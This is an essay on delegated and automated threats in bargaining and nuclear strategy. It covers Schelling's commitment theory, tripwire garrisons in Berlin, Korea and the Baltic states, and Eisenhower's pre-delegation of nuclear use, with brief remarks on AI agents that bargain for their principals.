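# Automated and delegated threats: tripwires, launch on warning, Perimeter and AI bargaining agents

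## Why anyone would bind themselves to carry out a threat

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a step that makes it hard or impossible for a party to do anything but what it announced. Governments have mostly used commitments to back up threats. Some of these are delegated commitments, which leave the execution to someone or something else, such as soldiers stationed where an invader would have to fight them, commanders with permission to fire nuclear weapons, or launch procedures that depend on radar. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to believe threats that would have ruined both of them if carried out. The subject has returned with AI systems that negotiate for people and organisations, since these might be able to bind themselves in ways that a government cannot.

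### Why threats are hard to believe

A threat is credible when its target believes that the threatener will carry it out if the stated condition is met. Some threats are credible without any effort because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling preferred to call these warnings. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, but if he says he will shoot, the trespasser has reason to wonder whether he means it. Threats between countries differ in the same way. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarked that nobody seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt whether American troops would defend France.

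Suppose a government announces that it will start a nuclear war if a rival seizes a certain island, and the rival seizes it. The government can accept the loss, or start a war in which it would lose most of its cities as well. Carrying out the threat can no longer prevent the seizure, so a government that weighs only future consequences won't do it. A rival who can foresee this will take the island.

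Game theorists formalize this reasoning as subgame perfect equilibrium, which allows only plans that a player would still want to follow at every point the game could reach. In a research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, the Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit, concludes that rational players do not carry out one-off threats against each other, because such threats are not credible. It also lists exceptions. A party that expects many similar disputes can build a reputation by carrying out its threats. People are also not always rational in this sense. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Players typically refuse unfair splits, even though refusing costs them money. Finally, a party can commit in advance to carrying out its threat.

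Schelling argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Say that defiance is worth 2 to the target if the threatener lets it pass and 0 if the threatener carries out the threat, while compliance is worth 1. If the target believes the threat, it will comply, because 1 is better than 0. The threatener's own loss is not part of that comparison, and it matters only because a large loss makes the threat harder to believe.

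### Removing one's own choice

Schelling's basic answer was that a party can gain by giving up options. He used the sale of a house as an example. A buyer who would pay up to $20,000 wants the seller to believe that his limit is $16,000, but he can't prove it just by saying so. Suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, promising to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so $16,000 becomes his real limit and the seller must accept it or lose the sale. Schelling saw that the seller could try to undo this commitment by offering the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. A commitment therefore holds only if nobody with the power to release it can be persuaded to do so.

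The military version is burning the bridge behind one's own army. An enemy who sees that the defenders can retreat may keep advancing because he expects them to do so. Schelling interpreted Chiang Kai-shek's decision to move a large share of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese mainland, in this way. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they had to fight if attacked, and the United States probably had to help them.

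The standard model is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose that a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 1, that neither gains or loses anything if both swerve, and that each loses 100 in a crash. Each driver's best choice is then the opposite of whatever the other does, and the payoffs don't determine who gives way. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other can only swerve and lose 1 or drive on and lose 100. Schelling described this tactic with a term from accident law, the "last clear chance", because the aim is to leave the other side as the only one still able to prevent the disaster.

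The trick works only if the other driver sees the wheel go and has not thrown out their own. AI agents that lock in demands before bargaining face the same danger of both sides committing. Schelling added that a target who cannot receive messages, or who plainly would not believe them, may discourage the threatener from making a commitment at all. But being unreachable does not help the target once the threatener is committed.

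A reputation for being willing to carry out threats can partly substitute for a binding commitment. Schelling's example is a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* whom the London police leave alone because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off. States have tried this too. In 1959 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling granted that such displays can frighten people but doubted that a government that has to look responsible could rely on them for long. It would need arrangements that bind it regardless of its leader's temperament.

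### Tying hands and sinking costs

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon sorted such arrangements into two groups. A government ties its hands when it makes backing down later more damaging to itself, for instance by making a public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking. It sinks costs when it spends resources that it cannot recover whatever happens, for instance by mobilising an army.

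Sunk costs and tied hands make a threat credible in different ways. A sunk cost is evidence of a government's motives, because a government that cared little probably wouldn't have paid it. But the money is gone whether the government then fights or yields, so having spent it may not affect that choice. Tied hands do affect it. Schelling described the Formosa Resolution of 1955, in which the US Congress backed the defence of Taiwan, as an act of this kind. Together with a treaty, he argued, it enlarged an American obligation that might not have impressed anyone before. Governments often combine the two methods. A garrison abroad, for example, costs money every year and also makes retreat humiliating.

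The historical evidence that costly threats are more believable is thin. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, the political scientist Todd Sechser reviewed a 2016 book by Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who argued that American threats lost their force once drones, contractors and a volunteer army had made war cheap for the United States. Chamberlain counted 19 American threats meant to make an opponent act, 11 of them from the Cold War, and found that 55% succeeded during the Cold War and 25% afterwards. Sechser disputed three of the Cold War successes, and without them the earlier rate falls to 27%. He also found the premise odd, since an opponent has little reason to doubt that a country will do something it finds cheap. Nineteen cases are too few to refute the idea that costly threats are more believable, but they give it no real support either.

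Delegating a threat to a machine is a way of tying one's hands, and *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), a study of automated nuclear threats, classifies it that way. It is an extreme case because a leader who has handed the launch to a machine may be unable to back down at all, while one who has made a public pledge can break it and survive the consequences.

### Deterring and compelling

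A threat can aim to stop someone from starting something, which is deterrence, or to make someone do something, for which Schelling coined the word compellence. If I park my car across the road, you decide whether to hit it. If you want to make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you cannot stop and only I can avoid the collision. This is harder to do, especially if your car takes longer to speed up than to brake.

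A deterrent threat needs no deadline and can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because nothing happens as long as it works. A compellent threat does need a deadline, and often the only way to commit to it is to start carrying it out. Someone who holds up a large bomb and demands that others leave is hard to believe until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that complying with a compellent threat is also more embarrassing, since everyone can see that the target gave in.

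Both kinds of threat depend on a promise not to carry them out if the other side complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save them. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects an attack regardless of what he does has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly. An automatic device with a reputation for going off by accident therefore makes the promise less believable, even though it strengthens the threat.

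### The threat that leaves something to chance

If a man in a rowing boat says he will drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, the companion won't believe him, because the man would never accept certain death. But the companion may row if the man starts rocking the boat, which creates a small risk of drowning that neither of them fully controls. The man can accept that risk without having decided to drown anyone.

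Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance. Its pure form is a black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, each time with a known probability of setting off total war, and the owner cannot switch it off until the other side has met his demands. If the risk is 1% a week, the chance of war over ten weeks is just under 10%, which leaves the opponent time to give in. Schelling thought that the more automatic the box was, the safer it might be, because the opponent would have no reason to hold out hoping the owner would lose his nerve first.

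He also worked out how small the risk can be. Suppose a target that defies the threat gains 1 if nothing happens and loses X if the threat is carried out, and let π be the probability that it is carried out after defiance. The target's expected result from defiance is (1 − π) − πX, which is negative when π is greater than 1/(1 + X). If X is 99, any probability above 1% is enough to deter the target, provided that the target believes the number and acts on it.

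No government has used such a box, but Schelling saw limited war as its real-world counterpart. Fighting over a small piece of territory raises the chance of general war through false alarms, panic or misread intentions, and both sides know it. If the opponent turns out to be unable to stop, a threatener who has created a one-in-twenty risk of general war still has a 95% chance of avoiding it.

Scholars dispute whether states can exploit this in practice. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a group of sceptics that includes Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence in their 2017 statistics and case studies that nuclear weapons are useful for coercion beyond self-defence. The theory shows that a shared risk could sway a rational opponent, but it doesn't establish that leaders can create a risk of the right size or that opponents will notice it.

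### Four forms of delegation

Every delegated commitment has a trigger, the condition that is supposed to set off the threatened action. It may also have an override, which is any way for a person to stop that action. The forms governments have tried differ mainly in who or what judges whether the trigger has been met, and in how much opportunity they leave for an override.

A tripwire force is a group of troops too small to stop an attack, stationed where an attack on them can be expected to bring in their home country. The government at home, not the troops, still decides whether to launch a response, but the soldiers' deaths would make it harder for the government to stay out.

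Pre-delegation gives commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions without a fresh order. A human still judges whether the conditions hold, and can refuse or misread the situation. When American politicians argued over such permission in 1964, Schelling thought part of the motive for granting it was to replace civilian hesitation with military boldness, or at least to give the enemy that impression.

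Launch on warning is a rule for firing missiles after sensors report an attack and before the attacking warheads land. People may still give the order, but they have only minutes to question the sensors' report.

A machine can carry out the threat itself, detecting the trigger and firing with no further human act. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation without the leadership, came close to this. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that the damage a nuclear war would do has no effect on a computer's actions unless programmers build it in, which removes the usual reason for disbelieving the threat. It also removes the usual reason for not carrying out the threat by mistake.

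Schelling observed that hiring an agent to negotiate can create a commitment in two ways. The agent may have instructions that nobody can change in time, or it may have interests of its own. An insurance company, for example, may go to court over a small claim to protect its reputation in later ones. An AI bargaining agent is an AI system that negotiates for a person or organisation, called the principal, and can make offers, promises or threats. When the principal leaves it to the system to carry out those threats, they are delegated commitments in the same sense as a launch rule.

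The Effective Altruism Foundation suggests that AI systems might be fairly transparent to one another, or able to modify themselves, which would make their commitments easier to verify. It also suggests that their commitments might be harder to verify, because AI systems lack the signals of intent that evolution gave humans, such as visible anger.

### What a false trigger costs

The argument so far favours commitment, but commitment also carries the risk of a false trigger, where the threat is carried out even though the other side has not done what it was warned against. A small model lets us compare the benefit with the risk.

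Take a defender over some period, say a year. Losing the disputed thing without a reply costs the defender L. Carrying out the threat costs D, which is much larger. Without a commitment nobody believes the threat, a challenge comes with probability q0, and the defender yields, so the expected cost is q0·L. With a commitment the probability of a challenge falls to q1, but if a challenge does come the threat goes off and costs D. If no challenge comes, which has probability 1 − q1, the commitment may still fire falsely, with probability f. The commitment pays if

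q1·D + (1 − q1)·f·D < q0·L.

Let L be 10, D be 1000, q0 be 0.5 and q1 be 0.001. These are illustrations, not estimates. Without the commitment the expected cost is 5. With it, the cost depends on f:

| Chance of a false trigger (f) | Expected cost with the commitment | Part due to false triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.004 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 10.0 |

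The break-even point is close to f = 0.004, or one false trigger in 250 years. Better deterrence would raise this limit only slightly, because even if the commitment prevented every challenge, f would have to stay below q0·L/D, which is 0.005. The more harm the threat would do compared with the value of what it protects, the more reliable the mechanism has to be, and past some point even perfect reliability is not enough. If D were 10,000, the remaining real challenges alone would produce an expected loss of 10, twice the expected loss with no commitment.

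These rates are also very hard to check. A system with f = 0.001 has a 97% chance of running for thirty years without a false trigger, and one with f = 0.005 has an 86% chance. Only the first is worth having, but we can barely distinguish them from a clean thirty-year record. Near misses are therefore more informative than the absence of a catastrophe.

Schelling, who did most to explain the appeal of automatic threats, had an early version of this model, in which the risk of accident grows with the strength of the threat. His example is a driver who speeds up to make an armed hitchhiker throw away his gun, but who may crash before the hitchhiker has time to comply. If the threat is carried out with probability π after defiance and with probability aπ by accident, and if success is worth 1 to the threatener and carrying out the threat means a loss of Y, the threat is worth making only when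 π is below 1/(a(1 + Y)). With a = 0.05 and Y = 999, the limit is 2%. The target described earlier complies only if the risk is above 1%, so a threat with π between 1% and 2% is worth making, while one that is certain to be carried out after defiance has a large expected loss from accidents. This is probably the best argument against making threats fully automatic.

The simple model assumes that the target knows about the commitment. If the defender keeps it secret, the probability of a challenge stays at 0.5 and the expected cost rises from 5 to about 500. The model also assumes that the opponent is free to hold back. An opponent who has already made a binding commitment to advance cannot be deterred, and if both sides have automatic systems, one system's response to a false trigger may be a genuine trigger for the other. Finally, f is unlikely to be constant, since Schelling expected the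 danger of accidental war to rise in a crisis, which is when the commitment is supposed to help.

The most important omission for design is the override. An override that catches false alarms lowers f. But if the target learns of it, q1 may rise, and with these numbers an increase from 0.001 to 0.005 cancels the whole benefit if the threat still goes off after a real challenge. The target has some reason to count on an override, because once a threat has failed to deter, both sides would like to call it off. Some governments have tried to rule this out in advance. Under a Norwegian directive of 1949, cited by Schelling, officers were to mobilise after an armed attack with or without an order, and to assume that any order to stop was false, even if it came in the government's name. Under a Swiss order of April 1940, soldiers were to regard any such message as enemy propaganda. Rules like these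 make resistance more believable, but they also mean that an officer who wrongly thinks an attack has begun would disregard a genuine order to stand down.

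## Tripwire forces in Berlin, Korea and the Baltic states

A tripwire force leaves a government far more room to override the threat than the Norwegian and Swiss orders did. An attacker who wants the territory has to fight the soldiers stationed there, killing some of them. Their deaths anger people in their home country, or make its leaders fear that the country will look weak if it does nothing, so the government sends a larger force. A would-be attacker who foresees this should leave the territory alone.

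Governments have wanted tripwires because treaties leave room to avoid fighting. The North Atlantic Treaty lets each member judge how much help to give an ally under attack, and France found a way out of its commitment to defend Czechoslovakia in 1938. It is harder for a government to stay out of a war once its own soldiers have been killed. Glenn Snyder, a strategist of Schelling's generation, wrote that an attacker facing tripwire troops "knows that an attack will automatically bring the United States into war". *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (Slack 2018), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, quotes this line and describes the tripwire as an automating mechanism that removes the option of not responding.

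But a president still has to order the response. The deaths make refusing politically harder, and an attacker has to guess whether they make it hard enough.

If an attacker sees an 80% chance that the deaths of tripwire troops will cause an outcry, an 80% chance that the outcry will move the government, and an 80% chance that the government will then act in time to matter, the chance of an effective intervention is about 51%. Whether that deters the attacker depends on the stakes. In Schelling's model, defiance is no longer worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 1/(1 + X), where X is the attacker's loss if punished and the prize is worth 1. If intervention could lead to nuclear war, X is enormous and even a small chance is enough to deter. If the attacker would lose only half of what the prize is worth, the chance has to exceed 67%, so 51% is too low. Much of the dispute about tripwires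 is over which of these situations applies at a given border.

### The Berlin garrison

Schelling's standard example was West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany. The United States kept about 7,000 soldiers there, and the Western allies together about 12,000, against a Soviet army that could have overrun them quickly. Schelling asked what so few men could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought their deaths would be so dramatic that the United States would have to respond. The city was also too small for the West to overlook a minor encroachment. He concluded that Berlin was one of the most impregnable military outposts of modern times.

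Schelling published this in 1966, long before historians could read Soviet and East German papers. In 2021, in War on the Rocks and a longer article, the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast used those papers to argue that the garrison had deterred nothing, because neither Stalin nor Khrushchev meant to invade. Soviet and East German leaders discussed the East German economy, the refugees leaving for the West, Western recognition of East Germany and closing the access routes, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. In the summer of 1961 their military planners worried about how NATO would react if they closed the border inside Berlin.

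This weakens Berlin as evidence that tripwires work, but it does not prove that the garrison was useless. Leaders may not discuss an invasion because they all assume it would mean war, and the minutes of their meetings would look the same if they had no interest in invading. The papers do rule out the claim that 12,000 men held back a Soviet government that was eager to attack.

The Soviet side put heavy pressure on the city without shooting at the garrison. It blocked the roads and railways in 1948, and East Germany built the Wall on its own side of the line in 1961. The garrison gave the West no obvious way to respond to either move, since no Western soldier had died.

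### Korea and Belgium

Reiter and Poast doubt that soldiers' deaths reliably bring a country into a war. Voters care about the burdens of a war as well as about honour, and a leader who wants to stay out can play the deaths down. By October 1941 German attacks on American destroyers had killed 126 sailors, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%. The United States also withdrew from Beirut after its losses there in 1983, and from Somalia after the fighting in Mogadishu in 1993. Those withdrawals are weaker evidence, because the troops were peacekeepers and not guarding an ally against invasion.

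Their other objection is that an attacker may expect to win before help arrives. Strategists call such a win a fait accompli. The prospect can tempt even an attacker who is sure that the deaths will cause outrage, because a quick conquest may give it better defensive ground and the loser's resources, so that anyone who wants to push it out faces a longer, bloodier war. In the formula above, a fait accompli lowers the chance of an effective intervention. It also lowers X, because the attacker expects to do better if the intervention comes.

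Their main evidence comes from Korea, where the American garrison shrank from a real fighting force to a token one within months. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said up to 20,000, a large number compared with the South Korean army, which he put at 60,000. Stalin declined, and named the Americans as one of his main reasons. By September most of them had left, and North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. American officials privately called the remaining force a "trip-wire".

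Kim returned to Moscow in April 1950 and promised victory within days. Stalin now agreed, telling him that the war "should be quick and speedy" so that the Americans would have no time to come to their senses. North Korea attacked on 25 June. Even after reports of the first American casualties reached him, Stalin pressed Kim to conquer the South before larger American forces could get there.

The United States intervened in Korea within days and fought for three years. The tripwire failed to deter the attack even though the response it was supposed to guarantee came. A sincere threat can still fail to deter if the target thinks it can achieve its aim before the response arrives.

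A rival explanation for the invasion is that the United States lacked credibility rather than strength. In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a Pacific defence perimeter that appeared to leave South Korea out, and Stalin may have taken this to mean that the United States would not fight. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a smokescreen, and that Stalin went on demanding secrecy and speed, which he would hardly have needed if he had thought the Americans indifferent. They seem right about the speech, but the case is weaker evidence about troop numbers, because between Stalin's refusal to support an invasion and his approval of one, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the communists won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion.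 A few hundred men in a country with which the United States had no defence treaty are also a poor test of what a garrison like Berlin's would have done.

Reiter and Poast's remaining case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had no troops. The German war plan required marching through Belgium fast enough to defeat France before Russia was ready. The Belgian chief of staff thought the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had only 25,000 when the Germans came. Alfred von Schlieffen, who first drew up the plan, wrote in 1912 that the march would succeed against the Belgian army alone but would be very difficult if the English army was present. Reiter and Poast infer that a substantial British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany and perhaps prevented the First World War.

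They think a token force would have changed nothing. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff in 1914, already expected Britain to fight, and he planned to win in the west before British forces could make a difference. If they are right, Germany believed the threat and attacked anyway. However, the argument concerns a deployment that never happened and that Belgian neutrality made politically very difficult. It also assumes that the generals' opinion of Britain counted for more in Berlin than the civilian leaders' opinion did.

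### Whether strength can arrive later

Slack thinks that a tripwire force can deter an invasion without any nuclear threat behind it. He argues that when another country's soldiers kill uniformed soldiers, this inflames nationalism in the victims' home country and makes it hard for the government to back down. An attacker can foresee this reaction because every modern state has experienced nationalism itself. For deterrence to work, he says, the defender must also be able to send enough follow-on forces to retake what was seized, or at least to trap the attacker in a long war of attrition.

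Slack tests this on cases that get less attention than Berlin. France sent troops to Chad and withdrew them several times between 1978 and 1987, while Libya was trying to dominate the country. Libya prevailed after the French left in 1980. When they returned in 1983, France declared a line in the desert that Libyan forces were not to cross. Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974 although British troops were on the island, and Slack attributes their failure to deter the invasion to Britain's inability to escalate. He also looks at the Taiwan crises of the 1950s, where the American tripwire consisted largely of ships and aircraft. These can reach a threatened place quickly, but they can also leave quickly, which a garrison under attack usually can't do.

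Slack does not expect a tripwire to prevent everything. A determined rival will turn to blockades, proxies, subversion and other methods short of open war. The history of Berlin fits this well.

Slack disagrees with Reiter and Poast less than their conclusions suggest. All three think deterrence requires the attacker to expect to fail. Reiter and Poast want the necessary strength in place on the first day, while Slack thinks it can arrive later if the attacker believes it will come. Korea in 1950 is compatible with both views, since Stalin was betting that American reinforcements would arrive too late. Slack's view is difficult to test because almost any failure can be explained afterwards as a lack of capacity to escalate, so a fair test has to fix in advance how much capacity is enough.

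Statistical studies have not settled whether tripwire forces deter attacks. Slack reports that recent studies often find little deterrent effect from small deployments. He objects that they treat troops as a sunk cost, which makes a small, cheap force a weak signal by definition. In his view, the real effect of such a force is to make retreat humiliating. Reiter and Poast concede that no research has yet shown that large deployments deter by signalling resolve rather than by adding strength. Selection bias also affects every study of this kind. Governments tend to send troops where they expect trouble, so places with garrisons may see more conflict than places without them, even if the garrisons reduce it.

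### What Americans tell survey researchers

The claim that deaths produce public pressure is easier to test, at least in a questionnaire. In a 2018 article for Good Authority, *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, the political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward described an online experiment with 1,200 participants. Each participant read five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. Musgrave and Ward varied 15 features of the scenarios at random, which let them estimate how much each feature changed support for American intervention.

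| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support (percentage points, approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops in the victim country | No US troops | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops there | No US troops | +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | No approval | +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | −6 |
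| Probable failure | Almost certain success | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | −8 |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | −17 |

The presence of troops raised public support about as much as a treaty did, and a force of tens of thousands added no more support than one of a few thousand. Expected losses and the odds of winning affected support several times as much. An attacker who can make the war look long and bloody could therefore cancel the garrison's effect on public opinion, which is roughly what Reiter and Poast expect a fait accompli to do.

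In these scenarios, however, the American troops were in the country but nobody had attacked them. Musgrave and Ward ran two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), in which participants read about attacks on American troops abroad. The attacks raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fitted a wish for revenge better than a concern for the country's reputation. The motive matters because anger may fade within weeks, while concern about reputation could last for years.

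Musgrave and Ward published "The Tripwire Effect" in the journal *Foreign Policy Analysis* in 2023. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that has long argued for fewer American troops abroad, presented the work as evidence that tripwires are misguided policy. The experiments can't establish this. Participants read a paragraph about imaginary deaths, which may affect them less than a week of televised funerals would. A tripwire also has to influence a president rather than the average voter, and where nuclear war is possible, even a chance of intervention that no opinion poll could detect may deter an attacker.

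Other experiments suggest that deaths matter more once a leader has made a public threat. Michael Tomz found that when a president threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing, Americans disapproved more strongly if the scenario mentioned 20 American deaths. Graeme Davies and Robert Johns found something similar in Britain with the deaths of four pilots. Both studies concern how the public punishes a leader who backs down rather than whether it supports a war, but the results fit the idea that a garrison works best alongside an explicit promise.

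Experimental wargames described in War on the Rocks are further evidence that lives drive escalation. Players escalated less when the crisis involved drones than when it involved crewed aircraft. This complicates a proposal that Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg made in *Rethinking Reassurance* (2018), which discussed Poland's wish for a permanent American base. They argued that the United States would reassure its allies better with advanced unmanned weapons and offshore forces than with vulnerable soldiers on the ground. Such weapons may well fight better than a small garrison, but they do not work as a tripwire if nobody minds much when they are destroyed.

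### The Baltic states

In Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO has had to choose between symbolic presence and local strength. In 2016 the alliance agreed to place a multinational battlegroup of about 1,200 troops in each of the three countries and in Poland. The Stimson Center recounts that in war games published that year by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Russian forces needed at most 60 hours to reach the capitals of Estonia and Latvia. A battlegroup could do little in such an attack except suffer casualties. Critics described the arrangement as deterrence by tripwire, and worried that Russia could take territory, dig in and use nuclear threats to discourage a counterattack.

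After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, NATO decided to expand the battlegroups to brigades of several thousand troops where and when necessary. Canada leads a brigade in Latvia, and Germany began stationing one in Lithuania in 2025. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine critical of American military commitments, cites Western estimates from the International Crisis Group that 22,000 troops from other NATO countries are in the Baltic states. That is about six times the combined size of the three original battlegroups, although the count may include other units. The Baltic states have 136,000 troops of their own, including reserves. Russia had only 20,000 ground troops in Kaliningrad, its territory between Lithuania and Poland, before it invaded Ukraine, and has far fewer there now.

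This is the kind of change that Reiter and Poast recommended. In the Washington Examiner's *US rightly warns Russia over threats to Latvia*, the commander of a Canadian unit in Latvia said that nothing across the border could destroy the brigade, and that NATO would add forces if that changed. He was claiming that his soldiers could hold, which nobody claimed of the Berlin garrison. But much of the improvement is due to Russia's army being busy in Ukraine. If the war ends and Russian units return north, the brigades could look more like tripwires again.

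Officials seem to have lost faith in tripwires at about the same time as scholars did. Ward describes a workshop in June 2022 at which policy practitioners doubted that tripwires were enough to deter Russia. They wanted larger forces able to fight and governments to prepare voters for the costs and risks.

A tripwire's effect also depends on whose soldiers are in it. The deaths of German and Canadian troops would put pressure on the German and Canadian governments, but only indirectly on the United States. The United States had 67,355 permanent active-duty troops in Europe in June 2025, and about 84,000 counting those on rotation, but it has sent only small rotating contingents to the Baltic states. Kochis, of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that these contingents have an outsized effect on perceptions in the region and help to deter a Russian attack. That is plausible,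 but the Korean evidence and the surveys call into question whether small American forces have this effect.

A rotating contingent is also easy to end, because a government only has to stop sending replacements. In 2026 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw thousands of troops from Germany. Christopher Smith, a State Department official, meanwhile gave Congress the kind of promise that tripwires were supposed to improve on, saying that the United States "remains firmly committed to standing with our Baltic allies", the Miami Herald reported.

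Korea shows that a larger garrison can be much harder to remove. *What's in a Tripwire* (Work 2022) describes how American policymakers have tried to reduce their forces there ever since the first troops arrived, and how presidents' attempts were delayed or cancelled. About 28,000 troops remained in the early 2020s. North Korea has not invaded again since 1953, but no one can tell how much the fear of killing Americans contributed, because the peace has other possible causes, including the South's own large army and the alliance treaty.

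### Deterrence without a war by mistake

The clearest success in these cases is Stalin's refusal in March 1949, and the force that impressed him was a third the size of the South Korean army. No comparable document shows an attacker who was ready to move but held back only because a few foreign soldiers would have died. Small forces have probably helped when strong reinforcements were available and the attacker expected them to arrive in time, as Slack argues for Chad. They have done little against attackers who expected to win quickly, or against pressure that killed no one.

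None of the cases above contains a false trigger, meaning a stray missile, a rogue unit or a misreported clash that kills soldiers and draws their home country into a war by mistake, although nobody has ordered an invasion. Reiter (2025) offers a general reason in *Untied Hands*. He argues that governments do not really tie their hands, because they fear being dragged into the wrong war and so make commitments that they can get out of. In his view, scholars have misunderstood five supposed hand-tying tools in this way, including tripwires, alliance treaties and the deliberate creation of risk.

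A chapter of *Untied Hands* finds that crises since 1945 have almost never escalated into war inadvertently. In the few exceptions, no government had deliberately created the danger to make a commitment more believable. In the Berlin crises, which the chapter covers, leaders on both sides carefully controlled the risks. The think tank CNAS (2024) similarly concluded that leaders often show restraint after an incident and that truly inadvertent wars are rare.

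If Reiter is right, a president can decline to avenge soldiers killed in a tripwire force. That discretion weakens the threat, because an attacker can exploit it, but it also makes the tripwire safer for everyone, because the president can wait a few days to find out how the soldiers died.

A president's discretion does not prevent every unwanted war, because an ally that feels safe behind foreign troops may take more risks. A February 2026 brief from the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy, warns that the Baltic states' confrontational approach to Russia could produce a crisis in which the United States must either risk a major war or stand aside. The United States would enter such a war deliberately, after a real attack, but it might still regret having put itself in a position where it had to choose.

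People who make the final decision can also believe a false report. In August 1964 American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin reported a North Vietnamese attack that almost certainly never happened, two days after a real one. President Johnson ordered air strikes within hours, and Congress passed a resolution that he later used to justify a much larger war. The destroyers were not a tripwire force guarding an ally, and Johnson's government was already leaning towards escalation. Still, humans controlled the decision throughout, and nobody caught the error before the aircraft took off.

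## Advance permission to use nuclear weapons, from Eisenhower to the Cuban missile crisis

In the 1950s American planners feared that a nuclear attack could leave the president only minutes to respond, or kill him before he could give an order. Their remedy was pre-delegation, which gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Dwight Eisenhower first granted it in 1956, and his instructions were still in force in October 1962, when American and Soviet officers with nuclear weapons faced each other around Cuba.

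### Why Eisenhower gave permission in advance

Advance permission to use nuclear weapons began with air defence. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study the danger of surprise attack. The panel reported that once radar had picked up Soviet bombers, there would be too little time to get presidential approval and still shoot them down far from their targets. It recommended making nuclear warheads the main armament of the air defences and giving the military "advance authority for the instant use" of them. Eisenhower agreed on 18 April 1956, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). The Archive is a research group at George Washington University that gets secret records declassified.

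Missiles made the problem worse. A Soviet bomber needed hours to reach the United States, but an intercontinental missile would need about half an hour, and a submarine near the coast could hit Washington even sooner. After such a strike, the surviving commanders might have working weapons but nobody entitled to order their use. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the instructions for Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles. It justifies the advance permission by the danger that an attack would disrupt communications.

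An enemy who believed that killing one leader would prevent retaliation would have a reason to try it. Pre-delegation removes that reason, provided the enemy knows or suspects that the permission exists.

### What the commanders could do

Eisenhower signed a broader authorisation on 22 May 1957. It could take effect only after the Pentagon and the State Department agreed on detailed instructions, and he did not approve those for the main commanders until late 1959. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic among the recipients.

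According to *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, a 1958 analysis by the secretary of the National Security Council, the 1957 text let the permission pass down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. Eisenhower resisted even that. He told officials that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he wanted to approve any such step himself.

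The instructions covered defending the United States against attack by air or sea, defending American forces abroad against Soviet or Chinese forces, and retaliating after a nuclear attack on the United States. They defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the country or to major American forces. Lay noticed that even a single submarine trying to slip into a major port counted as an attack, and that a commander could assume an unidentified submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese. He asked whether, in a Middle Eastern war, it might belong to someone else.

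In December 1958 Eisenhower asked whether the enemy had to use nuclear weapons before American commanders could. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* records that the answer was no. Any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas was enough, so if Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, its commander could have replied with nuclear weapons. Eisenhower was uneasy about this. If a submarine put two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, he asked, would the commander decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect his other ships? He also cited the Panay, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the kind of incident he did not want anyone to turn into a major war.

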